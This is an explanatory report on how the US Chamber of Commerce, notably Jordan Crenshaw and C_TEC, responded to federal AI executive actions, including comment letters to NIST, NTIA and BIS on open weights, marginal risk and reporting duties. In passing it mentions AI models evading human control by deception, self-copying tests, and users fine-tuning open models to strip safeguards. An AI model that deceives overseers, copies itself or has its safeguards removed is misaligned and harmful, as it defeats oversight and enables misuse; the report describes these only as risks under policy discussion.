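# Jordan Crenshaw and the US Chamber of Commerce on federal AI executive action under Biden and Trump

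## The Chamber, Jordan Crenshaw and the tools of executive action

The US Chamber of Commerce is the largest business lobby in the United States. Despite its name, it is a private association with no official role in government. The Chamber says its members range from small businesses and local chambers of commerce to industry associations and large corporations (*U.S. Chamber Endorses Rep. French Hill for Arkansas' Second Congressional District*, 2026). Since 2022 it has responded to each major White House action on artificial intelligence (AI), under President Biden and then President Trump, with press statements and with comment letters to the agencies that carry out the president's instructions.

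Most of that work comes from the Chamber Technology Engagement Center (C_TEC), which handles the Chamber's technology policy. The center says on its home page, *Chamber Technology Engagement Center*, that its purpose is to promote technology's role in the economy and argue for policies that encourage growth and innovation. It works for every business sector, so it represents firms that only buy AI systems as well as those that build them.

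### Crenshaw's post and the record of who spoke

Jordan Crenshaw, a lawyer, is senior vice president of C_TEC and runs its policy team day to day, according to his official U.S. Chamber of Commerce biography, *Jordan Crenshaw*. He also manages the Chamber's privacy working group, in which nearly 300 companies and trade associations develop model privacy legislation. Several of his statements on AI therefore mention a national privacy law. Before C_TEC, he led the Chamber's committee on telecommunications and e-commerce policy.

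The name of Crenshaw's center has become slightly uncertain. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *2026 Chamber Technology Priorities* assigns work on data centers to a "Technology and Innovation Policy Center". But Crenshaw signed the web version of the same priorities as senior vice president of C_TEC, and the center's home page still used that name and title in December 2026. He was a vice president in October 2022 and had become senior vice president by December 2024.

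Four of his statements mark out his public record on federal AI policy:

- On October 4, 2022, he objected to the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, in a statement from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022).
- On December 17, 2024, in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024), he welcomed a report by members of both parties in the House of Representatives. He found it close to the Chamber's own "sector-specific, risk-based approach" and looked forward to a national privacy law that would displace state ones.
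- On May 8, 2025, he backed Senator Ted Cruz's case for a light regulatory touch, which Cruz had made at a Senate hearing that day. Crenshaw compared AI to the early internet and asked for "a national policy, rather than a patchwork of state regulations", in a statement from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025).
- On December 11, 2025, he commended Trump's order against state AI laws, and added that Congress had to act to make a national policy permanent, in a statement from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025).

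Only the first and last of these are responses to the White House. Other Chamber officials responded to the two largest executive documents of the period. Tom Quaadman, executive vice president of C_TEC, responded to Executive Order 14110, Biden's AI order of October 30, 2023 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2023). Neil Bradley, the Chamber's executive vice president and chief policy officer, welcomed the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, a list of over 90 federal policy actions, in a July 2025 statement (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2025). Bradley also spoke for the Chamber when the White House published a framework for national AI policy in March 2026 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026).

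Michael Richards signed most of the comment letters, which contain the detailed requests. Richards (2024) wrote as C_TEC's director of policy to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary technical standards. By 2025 he was executive director, and in that role he commented on NIST's draft standard for testing AI systems. In the same role, Richards (2025) wrote to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) about regulations that hold AI back. The byline on an August 2025 article in which Richards (2025) praised the AI Action Plan now lists him as "Former Executive Director".

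### The objection to the Blueprint

The Chamber's dealings with the White House on AI in these years began with the Blueprint, a white paper with no legal force that OSTP published in October 2022. It set out five protections that people should have when automated systems make or shape decisions about them: safe and effective systems, freedom from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human to turn to instead.

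Crenshaw accepted the aim of protecting civil rights, provided that the country could still compete to develop what he called trustworthy AI. He said America could not stand aside while countries that do not share its democratic values took the lead. He objected to some of the recommendations, which he said could "handcuff America's ability to compete" if policymakers turned them into rules. He singled out the definition of "automated systems", which he thought was so broad that basic computing could come under the same oversight as highly complex decision systems.

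He said instead that a national privacy law was necessary, but that voluntary, risk-based frameworks should guide AI itself, and he pointed to the one NIST was then developing. (NIST published it in January 2023 as the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems.) He closed by promising concrete recommendations from the Chamber's AI commission early the next year.

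The complaint about the definition has some merit. OSTP's definition of an automated system covered almost any software that uses computation to determine outcomes or aid decisions. But OSTP excluded passive computing infrastructure, and it applied the five protections only to systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services, a limit Crenshaw did not mention. The Blueprint would therefore cover a spreadsheet that an agency used to decide who receives benefits, but not one in ordinary office use.

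C_TEC had been making the same argument about definitions for months. In February 2022 it told the Chamber's commission that the European Union's draft definition of AI arguably covered everything from a digital wristwatch up. C_TEC proposed limiting the term to systems that work without significant human oversight, learn from experience and improve with data. Under that wording, AI rules would not cover a formula that scores job applicants but never updates itself, regardless of its effect on them.

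### The 2023 commission and the risk-based approach

The Chamber set up its Commission on AI Competitiveness, Inclusion, and Innovation in 2022, led by two former members of Congress, the Democrat John Delaney and the Republican Mike Ferguson. The ten other commissioners came from think tanks, universities and companies such as IBM, Salesforce and Bank of America. The commission held five field hearings, heard 87 witnesses and published its report on March 9, 2023.

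The U.S. Chamber of Commerce treated its 2023 report, *Commission on Artificial Intelligence Competitiveness, Inclusion, and Innovation*, as its platform without endorsing everything in it. The report's cover carries a notice that it reflects only the commission's views. But two months later, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) presented the findings to the Senate Judiciary Committee and hoped that they would "serve as pillars for future legislative and regulatory action".

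The commission proposed that policymakers first list the laws that already apply to AI, such as those on discrimination, consumer protection, credit and privacy, and give agencies the money and staff to enforce them. Policymakers would then look for gaps, which the commission expected to find where AI does something new, affects people in an unusual way or works at a much greater scale. Its example was sexual deepfakes. Almost every state had a law against sharing intimate images without consent, but few of those laws covered fabricated images, and legislators could close the gap by amending them.

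The Chamber's risk-based approach means that new rules should apply only where existing law falls short, and that their strictness should depend on the danger of a particular use of AI. The commission proposed three classes (low to medium risk, high risk and unacceptable risk) and wanted regulators to sort uses by their effect on individuals and communities. It criticized the draft EU AI Act for declaring whole fields, such as education or employment, high-risk in advance. Within medicine, for instance, some of its respondents wanted to separate AI that directly affects a patient's care from AI that helps researchers early in drug development, since clinical trials will test the drug later.

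Some of the commission's recommendations would have bound companies. It recommended that the law require impact assessments for AI uses that affect legal rights, safety, freedom, housing, education, employment or health care, to determine which were high-risk. High-risk systems would have to meet legal safeguards and disclosure requirements before release, while lower-risk ones would be covered by industry standards and best practice. The commission declined to recommend compulsory outside audits, saying that experts had not yet agreed on standards for auditing AI. It also opposed banning whole categories of use except in extreme cases or where the conduct was already illegal.

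That goes further than Crenshaw's call five months earlier for voluntary frameworks. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Chamber of Commerce Calls for AI Regulation* (2023) described the report as a departure from the lobby's usual stance against regulation. The Chamber's own publicity was more cautious. The commissioners wrote that "a failure to regulate AI will harm the economy", but the press release that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) issued the same day changed this to a failure to "smartly regulate" it. Neither that release nor the online summary by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) listed the compulsory impact assessments.

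The press release also contrasted the report with the Blueprint, but the two agree closely on notice and explanation because the commissioners took their advice on it largely from the Blueprint. The commission was less consistent on definitions. It wanted laws to be technology-neutral and to focus on outcomes, yet it also followed C_TEC in asking for a legal definition that depends on whether software learns.

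Outside reactions to the commission's report differed. The Hill's *US Chamber commission says AI regulation should be 'top priority' for Congress* described it as short on specifics. That is true of institutions, since the commission suggested a coordinating body of agencies without saying which agency should lead it, but less true of impact assessments. The R Street Institute's *U.S. Chamber AI Commission Report Offers Constructive Path Forward* praised the report. R Street was not a neutral judge, since it is a think tank that favors free markets and one of its senior fellows, Adam Thierer, sat on the commission.

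The commissioners admitted the central difficulty, which is that somebody has to decide what counts as high risk and revisit that decision as systems change. The Chamber has still kept the same basic sequence in its priorities for 2026, with existing law and voluntary standards first and risk-based legislation second. Its model for such legislation is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the 2025 federal law against publishing intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent.

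### What a president can do without Congress

At a Chamber forum on September 20, 2023, deputy national security advisor Anne Neuberger announced that a comprehensive executive order was coming and called it a "bridge to regulation" (Crenshaw, 2023). OSTP director Arati Prabhakar said that Biden meant to use all the authorities he had.

Those authorities have limits. An executive order is a written directive from the president. Kevin T. Richards's *Executive Orders* (2021), written for the Congressional Research Service, explains that the Constitution does not mention such orders and no statute gives a general power to issue them. An order has the force of law only if it draws on a power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated, according to the same report. Orders appeal to presidents because they are faster than legislation or agency rulemaking. A president,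 Congress or a court can also undo an order, the service notes in a primer on presidential transitions. Nor can a president simply override state law, which takes an act of Congress, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *President Trump's Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework"* (2025).

Most of an order's practical effect comes through agencies. The president gives an agency a task and usually a deadline. The agency often begins with a request for information, a public call for written views. NIST did this for its tasks under Biden's order. In a letter on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's website, business groups promptly asked for at least 60 more days to reply.

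The next step depends on the agency's powers. NIST can publish guidance, which companies are free to ignore, although it can become binding if a contract or later law refers to it. To bind companies itself, an agency generally needs a statute that lets it regulate. It then publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and issues a final rule. A final rule is also harder to undo than an executive order. A new president can revoke an order in a day, but an agency normally has to repeat the rulemaking process to repeal a rule.

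Courts also check agencies through the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022. The doctrine requires an agency that claims power over a matter of vast economic or political significance to show that Congress clearly gave it that power. Quaadman cited the doctrine as a warning to regulators in his statement on Biden's order.

### Executive Order 14110

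Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023. It used nearly all of these tools, and only some of its provisions placed duties on private companies.

| Subject | What Biden ordered | Kind of action |
|---|---|---|
| Safety reporting | Developers of the largest models tell the government about their work and share safety test results | Binding on companies, under the Defense Production Act |
| Standards and red-teaming | NIST writes guidelines for safe AI and for red-teaming, in which testers simulate attacks on a system to find its flaws | Voluntary guidance |
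| Open model weights | The Commerce Department seeks public views on models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download, and reports to the president | Consultation and report |
| Civil rights | Agencies advise landlords, federal benefits programs and federal contractors on avoiding biased AI tools | Guidance, and enforcement of existing law |
| Workers | The Labor Department writes principles for employers, and the president's economic advisers study the effect on jobs | Voluntary principles and report |
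| Federal use | The White House budget office sets requirements for the government's own AI, and agencies appoint chief AI officers | Binding on agencies |

Biden also directed agencies to promote competition in AI, including for small businesses, and told the Commerce Department to write guidance on labeling AI-generated content, according to Fox Business' *Big tech, trade groups react to Biden's AI executive order*.

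Biden overstated the order's reporting requirement. In the Biden administration's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), he said that companies would have to prove their most powerful systems safe before anyone could use them. The order required developers to report, but gave no agency the power to approve or refuse a model. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which Biden said the government uses "in the most urgent of moments", such as war or the development of COVID vaccines. He needed legislation to go beyond such existing powers, and he said in the same speech that Congress still had to act.

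## The response to Biden's order and the advice to NIST and NTIA

Tom Quaadman responded to Executive Order 14110 for the Chamber on October 30, 2023, the day Biden signed it. He began by writing that competition with China in AI was so fierce that it was unclear which country would lead. In the statement, published on the Chamber's website, he said he wanted the United States to create a risk-based framework for AI, backed by industry standards, and called the order "a step towards achieving that goal." He welcomed its aims of attracting highly skilled workers, funding coordination within the government and speeding up the writing of standards.

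He objected mainly to the schedule. Biden had given agencies short, overlapping deadlines, and Quaadman feared that they would have too little time to hear from companies and others, would write ill-informed rules and would cooperate less with one another. This complaint fits poorly with his praise for faster standards, since agencies had to write those standards on the same tight timetable.

He also warned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees lenders and other financial firms. He wrote that they should not treat the order as "a license to do as they please" and should stay within the powers Congress had given them.

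The next day the White House (2023) published a page of reactions from people who, it said, had "applauded" the order. It accurately quoted Quaadman's sentence of appreciation but nothing else from his statement, leaving out his criticism of the deadlines and his warnings to two agencies. The White House did print some reservations from others. Representative Suzan DelBene said that executive action "can only take us so far", and Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO union federation, saw "much ground to cover". Both wanted the government to do more, while Quaadman wanted agencies to slow down and keep within limits. Fox Business reported both his praise and his criticism.

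### The refused extensions

NIST (2023) published its request for information on December 21 and set a deadline of February 2, 2024, which left 43 days, including the holidays. The Chamber and 11 other business groups asked for at least 60 more, but NIST refused. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Coalition Multi Trade NIST Extension Request* (2024), dated January 9, the groups argued that the questions were too complex to answer well in the time, and that the holidays would reduce the number of informed replies. Axios' *Industry pushes for AI executive order comment delay* (2024) had reported on the letter a day earlier.

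In March, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications and technology policy, also refused to extend a comment deadline. It had published a request for comment on open AI models on February 26. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Multi-Association NTIA Comment Extension Request* (2024), sent by four groups including the Chamber, asked for another 60 days, citing the breadth of the questions. The Chamber dated its comments March 27, 30 days after NTIA published its request for comment.

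The president's timetable left the agencies little time to spare. Biden had given the Commerce Department 270 days, until late July 2024, to produce a plan for promoting AI standards abroad, one of the tasks in NIST's request. With the extension, comments would have kept arriving until early April.

The Chamber said that the refusals allowed businesses to give only "limited feedback". Its letter to NIST looks hurried. It misstates the order's number as 14410, and a footnote contains the drafting note "(Cite Gensler AI Letter)". But NIST accepted submissions of up to 25 pages, and the Chamber used only a few. The Chamber also predicted that NTIA would lack robust feedback, yet NTIA received 332 comments. The count doesn't measure their quality, but the short period did not keep most interested groups away.

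### The February 2024 letter to NIST

NIST wanted help with several tasks Biden had assigned it, including a generative AI companion to the AI Risk Management Framework (generative AI systems produce text, images or other content), guidelines for red-teaming, and a report on how to detect and label synthetic content, meaning content that AI has generated or altered. On red-teaming, for example, it asked what the method can and cannot find, in what order testers should work, who should sit on a team and whether small organizations could afford one. It said it was especially interested in "specific and actionable" information.

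Michael Richards, who signed the reply from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), mostly offered principles. He argued above all against "one-size-fits-all" guidance. He repeated the Chamber's risk-based argument and added that companies differ widely in money, staff and expertise. A hospital that uses a chatbot to summarize patient records needs stricter tests than a shop that uses it to write advertisements, and the shop probably could not staff a red team. Richards asked NIST to build on its existing framework, address the risks of particular sectors and show how its advice fits the laws those sectors already follow. He also wanted NIST to bring standards that industry supports to international standards bodies.

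Crenshaw's most concrete request on red-teaming was for NIST to explain how far companies that buy AI systems could rely on a vendor's tests. Many of the Chamber's members lack this guidance.

Richards wrote that developers alone could not solve the problem of synthetic content and that any response should depend on the industry and the use. He took no position on watermarks (hidden marks that identify AI-generated content) or the other techniques NIST had asked about, and called for further discussions.

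He went into more technical detail on hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce false statements. He explained that these models make predictions from statistical patterns in their training data, some of which is unreliable. He proposed choosing the data more carefully, drawing on audio and video as well as text, and using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model toward the higher-rated ones. He gave no evidence of how well these methods work. NIST had mentioned hallucinations only once, as an example of a risk that red teams might look for.

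### The case for open models

NTIA ran the consultation on open model weights that Biden had ordered. It covered dual-use foundation models, which the order defined as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters. A model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception.

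In the reply from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), Richards defended open models on economic and security grounds. He said they let developers build new products in fields such as medicine, marketing and cybersecurity. He also stressed the needs of small businesses, citing a Chamber report in which 71% of them planned to adopt the latest technology, including AI. That figure covers technology in general, so it is weak evidence about open models. On security, he argued that more people can examine a model with public weights, so they can find and fix its flaws quickly. He urged NTIA to rely on "sound science" rather than "unsubstantiated concerns" that open models are more dangerous.

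NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) also describes security drawbacks of open models. Users can remove an open model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples). The developer cannot see how they use the model or take back downloaded copies. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor use and block people who abuse the model, though determined users sometimes get around its safeguards too.

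Richards noted that companies can have valid reasons to withhold code, data or weights, and he did not ask the government to make them publish their models. In effect, the Chamber wanted to leave the choice to each developer.

Crenshaw asked NTIA to keep the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, because a broader one could burden researchers and developers whose models are less powerful. He also objected to using computing power as a measure of risk and wanted NTIA to focus on marginal risk instead.

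### Marginal risk and the human baseline

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond what existing technology makes possible. Suppose that phishing emails fool 3 in every 100 recipients when criminals write them without AI, 6 when they use models that anyone can already download, and 7 when they use a new open model. The new model's marginal risk is one extra victim per 100, even though criminals who use it fool more than twice as many people as those without AI. A regulator judging the model by its marginal risk would have little reason to restrict it. If emails written with the new model fooled 20, the marginal risk would be 14 and the case for restriction much stronger.

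NTIA later turned the idea into three conditions. The risk from a model with open weights must exceed the risk from a closed model, from other technology such as search engines or smaller AI models, and from open models already released. The third condition matters most when a government is considering restricting new releases. In the phishing example, if a closed commercial model already let criminals fool 7 people in 100, opening the weights of an equally capable model would not increase the risk.

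The test does not always favor open models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) describes cases where they create new risks, such as when someone fine-tunes one to make sexual images of a particular person without consent. Kapoor and colleagues also warned that AI-generated child sexual abuse material might overwhelm the police. Anyone applying the test therefore has to consider existing defenses as well as existing tools.

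Richards proposed a related comparison, the Chamber's "human-baseline approach", in a September 2022 letter, while NIST was still drafting its framework (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2022). He wanted to measure AI against "human legacy systems", not against "vague AI-related risks without meaningful context", and warned that companies might adopt less AI if NIST left the comparison out.

A bank's loan officers, for instance, might wrongly reject 8 of every 100 applicants who would have repaid, while an AI system would wrongly reject 5. Measured against the human baseline, the AI system is an improvement, even though it still harms 5 people. This comparison is sensible, but it can miss who bears the errors. If all 5 people belonged to one ethnic group, the bank might break discrimination law despite making fewer wrongful rejections overall.

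Both tests depend on a baseline, and for marginal risk the baseline is hard to measure and keeps changing. If five more open models appear and each lets criminals fool one more person in 100, every model passes the test, but criminals now fool 12 people in 100 instead of 7. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk rises without anyone detecting it. Developers make the problem worse by choosing different baselines, which makes their results hard to add up.

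NTIA wrote that quantifying marginal risk would be "extremely difficult" even for someone who could perfectly predict how well future models would perform. Most research on capabilities examines models that are already public, so researchers might find evidence of danger only after a release that nobody can reverse.

The baseline has moved since then. In July 2024 NTIA stated that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than information on the internet. By August 2025 OpenAI was treating its ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). A new open model with the same abilities as ChatGPT Agent would therefore have looked far more dangerous in 2024 than in 2025.

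Developers can still make useful comparisons. OpenAI's researchers compared their open-weight model, gpt-oss, with the downloadable models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They gave such comparisons more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases because a company can do little to intervene once the weights are public. But the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations do not systematically measure models against a baseline. A comparison at release also cannot establish what people will do with a model after fine-tuning it.

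Marginal risk can still be useful despite these problems, since a regulator could combine it with a fixed limit on total risk. NTIA cautioned that releasing an unsafe model is not wise just because equally unsafe models already exist. The Chamber's letters to NTIA and NIST did not include a limit on total risk.

### The September 2024 letter on misuse guidelines

In July 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST, asked for comments on NIST AI 800-1, a draft of voluntary guidelines on the deliberate misuse of dual-use foundation models. The draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), set out seven objectives for developers, from anticipating misuse before they build a model to reporting on it after release.

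The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) posted its reply on September 10, in a version that names no signatory. It objected that the draft focused "entirely" on the original developers and gave them unrealistic responsibilities. The objection was mostly fair. The institute acknowledged that other companies also play important roles, but it wrote its recommendations for developers because it said they have the most influence over a model's capabilities and safeguards. A developer may have no way of knowing that another company has weakened a safeguard by fine-tuning the model. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), which had joined both requests for more time, also asked the institute to cover the companies that adapt and use models.

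The Chamber's complaint that the draft did not use marginal risk was weaker. The institute had not adopted the term, but it had asked developers to estimate how much a model would help an attacker "compared to alternative resources", including other AI models and digital tools. The Chamber also said that the draft lacked specific guidance on red-teaming, but the institute had made nine recommendations on the subject, such as using independent outside experts and allowing for attackers who have more time or money than the testers.

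On open models, the Chamber feared that the draft's criteria could cut companies off from the best ones, though it did not say which criteria it meant. Two likely candidates are the advice to release weights only after adequately managing the risk of misuse and the advice to monitor how people use a model, which a developer cannot do when people run the model on their own computers. A cautious developer might respond by withholding the weights. The institute had recognized part of this problem and suggested that developers of open models look for other signs of misuse.

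The Chamber supported keeping records of how companies manage misuse, but it asked NIST to confirm that companies did not have to publish them, because the details could help attackers. The draft already allowed companies to share such records with "select parties" only, and it separately recommended regular public reports.

### What the agencies adopted

NTIA (2024) issued its report on July 30, 2024, and in the accompanying fact sheet supported making the key components of powerful models widely available. The U.S. AI Safety Institute (2025) released the second draft of AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, on January 15, 2025, five days before Trump revoked Biden's order. The two documents met several of the Chamber's requests, some only in part.

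| The Chamber's request | What the agency did |
|---|---|
| Keep the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model | NTIA kept it, but noted that it excludes many capable models with fewer than 10 billion parameters |
| Judge models by marginal risk | NTIA did so, and the AI Safety Institute applied its second draft to marginal risk |
| Base policy on open models on sound science | NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions and recommended monitoring, but left room for later restrictions and, "if appropriate", compulsory audits |
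| Cover everyone involved in building and using AI | The institute added advice for eight groups, from cloud providers to the public, but kept developers as its main audience |
| Compare AI with human performance | The institute told developers to compare a model with the tools already available to attackers |
| Let companies keep records of misuse risks private | The institute said that companies could limit who sees sensitive details, but still recommended public reports |

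The institute also changed its advice on acceptable risk, a change the Chamber had not requested in its letter. In the first draft, it told each developer to set a level of misuse risk that it would not accept. In the second, it told developers to match safeguards to a model's expected capabilities and to consider their own tolerance for risk.

None of this shows that the Chamber influenced either agency. NTIA reported that commenters generally agreed on using marginal risk, and the Chamber was one of hundreds of commenters. In its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NIST credited feedback from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society but did not say who had prompted which change. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI, wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft*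 (2025), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, also welcomed several changes in line with its earlier feedback.

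## Reporting duties for developers of the largest models

Companies could ignore the advice from NIST and NTIA, but section 4.2 of Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. Owners of very large computing clusters (groups of linked machines powerful enough to train such models) would also have to report.

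The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law meant to ensure American industry can supply the national defense. Biden had already used it to ease a baby formula shortage and promote renewable energy, according to The Washington Times (2024). For the AI reports, the administration relied on a part of the Act that lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of what industry can contribute to defense. An earlier executive order had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

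On January 26, 2024, BIS sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning these models. On September 11, it published a proposed rule in the Federal Register, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), that would require regular reports.

BIS tied the reports to defense by pointing out that makers of military aircraft, signals equipment and cybersecurity software already use AI. It said the government needed to know who was building more powerful models, whether they were reliable enough for military use, how well companies protected them, and whether an enemy could use them to develop weapons.

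### What BIS proposed

Either of two activities would trigger the duty:

- running a training run of more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), where an operation is a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication
- acquiring or building a cluster with a theoretical maximum of more than 10^20 operations per second for AI training and network links faster than 300 gigabits per second

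Running at its theoretical maximum speed, a cluster at the threshold would complete 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or 11 to 12 days. At 40% of that speed, it would take about 29 days. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, made the 11-to-12-day calculation in its *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) and suggested that a cluster threshold of 10^19 operations per second might be better.

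BIS had also changed the order's definition of a cluster, raising the required network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the condition that all the machines be in a single data center. It left models trained mainly on biological sequence data to a separate survey. Biden had set a much lower threshold for those models, 10^23 operations.

The duty would apply to American companies, including their foreign branches, and to universities, research centers and individuals. It would work in four steps:

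1. By the 15th of January, April, July and October, the company emails BIS about any activity above the thresholds that it has under way or plans for the next six months.
2. BIS sends questions, which the company must answer within 30 days.
3. The company has 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify one, though it can ask for more time to clarify.
4. A company with nothing more to report confirms this each quarter for seven quarters, after which it can stop.

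BIS would ask how the company trained its models and protected the training process, who held the model weights, and how the models had performed in red-team tests. It particularly wanted results from tests of whether a model could copy itself, find and exploit software flaws, or help people make biological weapons.

### The Chamber's letter of October 11, 2024

On the last day for comments, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce submitted *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024), a letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo in a version that names no signatory. The Chamber did not ask BIS to drop the reports, and it did not challenge the use of the Defense Production Act or the computing thresholds. BIS had little freedom to abandon the duty anyway because, as it noted, Biden's order dictated much of what companies had to report.

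The Chamber's main request was for annual reports, because it saw too little justification for quarterly ones. Annual reporting would save companies work but could delay notice to BIS. For example, a company that reported only each January and still looked six months ahead might decide in August to train a model and finish in September. BIS would first hear of the model the following January, whereas the quarterly schedule would require a report in October at the latest. The Chamber did not say whether companies should look further ahead if they reported less often.

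The Chamber also asked for clearer instructions, followed by meetings between BIS and the companies likely to fall under the rule. It asked, for example, whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported. BIS had partly answered this by promising that companies with no changes could send a simple notice. But the question was reasonable, because BIS had also written that a company must keep filing for as long as it met the reporting requirements, and the draft regulation had no instructions on how to treat an existing cluster.

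The Chamber's request for confidentiality was largely unnecessary, because BIS had already promised to treat all the information as confidential under the Defense Production Act, which bars disclosure unless the president finds that withholding the information would harm the national defense. But BIS had not mentioned the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, and the Chamber wanted an explicit exemption from it. The Chamber also asked for secure storage, which BIS had invited suggestions about.

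### The 5,000 hours

BIS estimated that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents. Elsewhere in the notice, it assessed that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. The Chamber divided 5,000 by 15 and concluded that BIS expected each company to need "a maximum of 333 hours" a year.

That should have been a minimum. If the total is fixed, the average rises as the number of companies falls:

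| Companies reporting | Average hours a year | Average hours a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 333 | 83 |
| 10 | 500 | 125 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 250 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 1,250 |

Even with 15 companies, 333 hours is an average, so some would need more.

BIS did not show how it reached 5,000. It did not give the hours per report, the number of staff, or the number of respondents it had assumed. The range of zero to 15 comes from a separate passage explaining why the rule would not burden small businesses. BIS also did not make clear whether "new respondents" included companies that had answered the January survey.

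After surveying its members, the Chamber said the estimate was too low because a company would need to involve its computing, modeling, testing, forecasting and legal teams. Under the estimate, each of those five teams would have about 17 hours a quarter if 15 companies reported, which looks short for compiling test results and security measures. If only five companies reported, each team would have 50 hours. The Chamber gave no estimate of its own, so its letter does not show how far off BIS's estimate was.

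### What other groups asked for

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, made a similar case. It asked for reports once or twice a year, with 60 days to answer follow-up questions. It also thought the estimate was far too low, but correctly described 333 hours as an average across 15 companies.

CCIA was more specific than the Chamber on several points. It wanted BIS to publish its security procedures and find a safer channel than email. It also asked for a common method of counting computing power and said that the definition of a "training run" was unclear. A developer might use 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model on text and then 4 × 10^25 to improve it through reinforcement learning, which together exceed the threshold although neither stage does alone. BIS defined training to include both stages but did not explain whether to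 add their operations together.

The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* supported collecting information about the industry but opposed using computing power as the trigger for reporting. The center, part of a technology policy think tank, also worried that it can be hard to say who owns an open-source model's weights or who should report on their security, since many people may contribute informally and across borders.

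The Future of Life Institute wanted BIS to collect more information. It proposed that companies report unexpected dangerous capabilities within a week and submit the raw data from red-team tests, including unusual results. In its example, 100 biology experts test whether a model helps them develop a weapon. They might improve by 10% on average, while ten of them improve by 20%. A company that reported only the average would hide those ten results, which matter most. The institute also asked for a confidential channel for employees and a national registry of large collections of advanced chips.

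The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, likewise proposed a voluntary channel for employees and outsiders, and extra reports between the quarterly dates, in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*. It also wanted BIS to share important safety information with other organizations, which would conflict with the Chamber's request for confidentiality unless BIS strictly limited who could see the information.

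These groups disagreed mainly about what the reports were for. Annual reports would be enough for a general survey of the industry but would come too late to warn the government about a dangerous model.

### Computing power as a threshold

Six months earlier, in its letter to NTIA, the Chamber had objected to using computing power as a measure of risk. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *240327 Comments Dual Use Foundation AI NTIA Final* (2024), Michael Richards wrote that FLOPs, or floating-point operations, did not provide "the appropriate quantitative metrics based on benchmarks and evaluations". He gave the subject one sentence, and he defined FLOPs as operations per second, which measures a computer's speed, whereas Biden's threshold for models counted the total operations used in training. The Chamber did not repeat the objection to BIS, although BIS had asked for comments on its thresholds.

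The Center for Data Innovation added that a model trained with a lot of computing power might pose little threat, while a better-performing model trained with less could be more dangerous. It wanted thresholds to be based on performance and to change as AI improved.

But BIS wanted six months' notice, so it needed a measure companies could estimate before training a model. They can estimate computing power because they know which machines they will use and for how long, but they cannot yet run tests on the model. BIS also used computing power only to decide who had to report. The reports would contain test results, the kind of evidence Richards preferred.

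A fixed compute threshold can miss highly capable models. Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Claude's developer, Anthropic, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations. These included some of the most capable models of their time. According to a discussion begun by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, the total already covers reinforcement learning, so adding up the stages of training would not bring those models over the threshold.

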